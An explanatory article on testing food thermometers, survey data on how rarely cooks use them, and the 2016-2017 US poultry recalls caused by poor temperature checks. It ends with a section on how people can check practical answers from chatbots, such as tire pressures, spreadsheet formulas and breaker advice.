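Most food thermometers are accurate to within 2 to 4°F, according to FSIS. To test one, the cook fills a large glass with finely crushed ice, tops it up with cold water, stirs, and inserts the stem at least two inches deep without touching the glass. After 30 seconds the thermometer should read 32°F. In boiling water it should read 212°F at sea level and less at altitude, about 208°F at 2,500 feet. Some models have a nut or a setting for correcting the error, and with others the cook can allow for it by cooking to a higher reading. For example, FSIS tells processing plants that if a thermometer is accurate to within 1°F, they should cook to at least 166°F to be sure of reaching 165°F.

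A thermometer can pass both tests and still be wrong at temperatures in between. Langsrud and colleagues tested three thermometers of each of eight models, which cost from 5 to 200 euros. On average, the cheapest model was within 1°C in both ice water and boiling water. In a 70°C water bath, however, it read 64.3°C, about 10°F too low. That error would only lead someone to overcook the chicken, but an equally large error in the other direction would be dangerous. Neither kitchen test would reveal it, but comparing the thermometer with a different model in the same pan of hot water would.

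A good thermometer doesn't have to be expensive. A 12-euro model in the same test was accurate to within a degree at all three temperatures, and its reading settled in four seconds at 70°C. Three of the five consumer models took about 14 seconds or longer, which is a nuisance when each piece needs several readings.

### How many cooks measure

Terry, Chambers and colleagues (2025) asked 1,024 Americans about the last time they had grilled (*Self-Reported Food Handling Behaviors of U.S. Consumers While Grilling Poultry and Meat*). About a quarter had used a thermometer (29% of those who grilled poultry and 23% of those who grilled other meat). Cutting the meat open and looking at its color were both more common. The paper's discussion section gives a lower figure for thermometer use than its results do, about a fifth.

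The true figure may be even lower, because people tend to report safer habits than researchers observe. In the European study, one of the 75 filmed households used a thermometer for chicken, while 6.8% of the 3,969 households in a separate survey said they did. The filmed sample is small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

In Ireland, more people own thermometers than use them for everyday cooking. Food Safety News (2024) reported that 38% of home cooks on the island owned one, up from 17% three years earlier. In Safefood's survey of 904 adults in May 2026, use depended heavily on the food:

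| Food | Used a thermometer |
|---|---|
| Whole chicken or turkey | 55% |
| Whole cuts of beef or lamb | 31% |
| Chicken breasts | 26% |
| Burgers | 16% |
| Sausages | 10% |

The 55% is higher than the share who owned a thermometer two years earlier. Ownership may have kept rising, or the figure may cover only people who cook whole birds. People check the temperature of burgers and sausages least often, although ground meat is riskier than a whole cut of beef.

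People who don't measure the temperature of their food rarely learn that they should. In the American survey, 92.5% were content with how well done their meat was, and only 2.6% said that some pieces had been undercooked. Yet Terry and colleagues cite a study in which 70% of the chicken pieces that people judged done by eye were undercooked and contained live *Campylobacter*. Langsrud and colleagues cite two other American studies, in which 24% and about 40% of people cooked chicken to below the official temperature.

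A temperature alone therefore doesn't help most cooks. A search summary that correctly gives 165°F for chicken is no use to someone who can't measure it, and may falsely reassure them if they then judge the chicken by its color. The summary would be more useful if it also said that the cook needs a thermometer and where to put it. People who search for an internal temperature are probably more likely than others to own a thermometer, since the number is of little use without one, but they may still put the thermometer in the wrong place.

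Terry and colleagues mention a 2018 study of people grilling before football games, in which a food-safety campaign raised thermometer use from under 40% to almost 60%. In Safefood's survey, people's reasons for not using a thermometer included not knowing how to use one and not knowing what temperature to look for. A correct summary could solve the second problem by stating the temperature.

### The recalls of 2016 and 2017

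Measuring can fail even when professionals do it and record the results. In 2016 and 2017, undercooked ready-to-eat poultry was recalled five times in the United States. According to FSIS, the plants had recorded the poultry reaching their minimum temperature of 160°F or 165°F, but some pieces may still have gone on sale undercooked.

Investigators found that plants had taken temperatures away from the coldest spot, or had averaged several readings instead of recording the lowest. An average can hide an undercooked piece. Suppose three chicken breasts measure 175°F, 171°F and 149°F. Their average is 165°F, so the record looks fine. But the third breast, if it is lean, would have to stay at 149°F for more than three minutes to be safe.

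The investigators also found reasons why some pieces were colder than others. Sometimes the raw meat was still partly frozen, or an oven held more than its usual load. In one method, bags of poultry lay stacked in a water bath, so the hot water couldn't surround each bag. A conveyor belt that ran faster than normal shortened the cooking time.

Most of this can happen at home when a breast is still icy in the middle or the grill is crowded. Half of the people in the American grilling survey had checked only a few pieces, and 22% had checked every one. A cook who doesn't want to measure every piece should at least measure the thickest one and the one from the coolest part of the grill, since the piece that looks most done is nearly useless as a check on the others.

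### Tests for other practical answers

A cook can use a thermometer to check whether the food is hot enough without relying on anything an AI system wrote or any page it retrieved. People can test many other practical answers in a similar way, as long as they know which part of the answer the test covers.

Tire pressure is a close parallel. If a chatbot gives 35 psi for a particular car, a gauge can show whether the tires are at 35 psi, but not whether that is the right pressure. Someone who trusts the chatbot could use an accurate gauge and still inflate the tires to the wrong pressure. The correct figure is on the manufacturer's label, usually inside the driver's door.

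A test of a spreadsheet formula can cover more of the answer. If the formula should add up the sales for March, the user can try it on five made-up rows and compare the result with a total worked out by hand. A correct result shows that the formula handles rows like those, but blank cells and dates typed as text remain untested unless the made-up rows include them.

Like a thermometer, other tools used to check an answer sometimes need checking themselves. Suppose a chatbot says that switching off a certain breaker will cut the power to a kitchen outlet. If a voltage tester stays dark at that outlet, either the outlet or the tester's battery may be dead. Trying the tester first on an outlet known to be live shows whether it works, though the result still applies only to the wires the person has tested.

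Other claims cannot be tested safely. Nobody should check a drug dose by taking it or identify a wild mushroom by eating it. These have to be checked beforehand with a reliable source or someone qualified to judge. Eating the chicken is also a poor test of a cooking temperature, because undercooked chicken often makes nobody ill.
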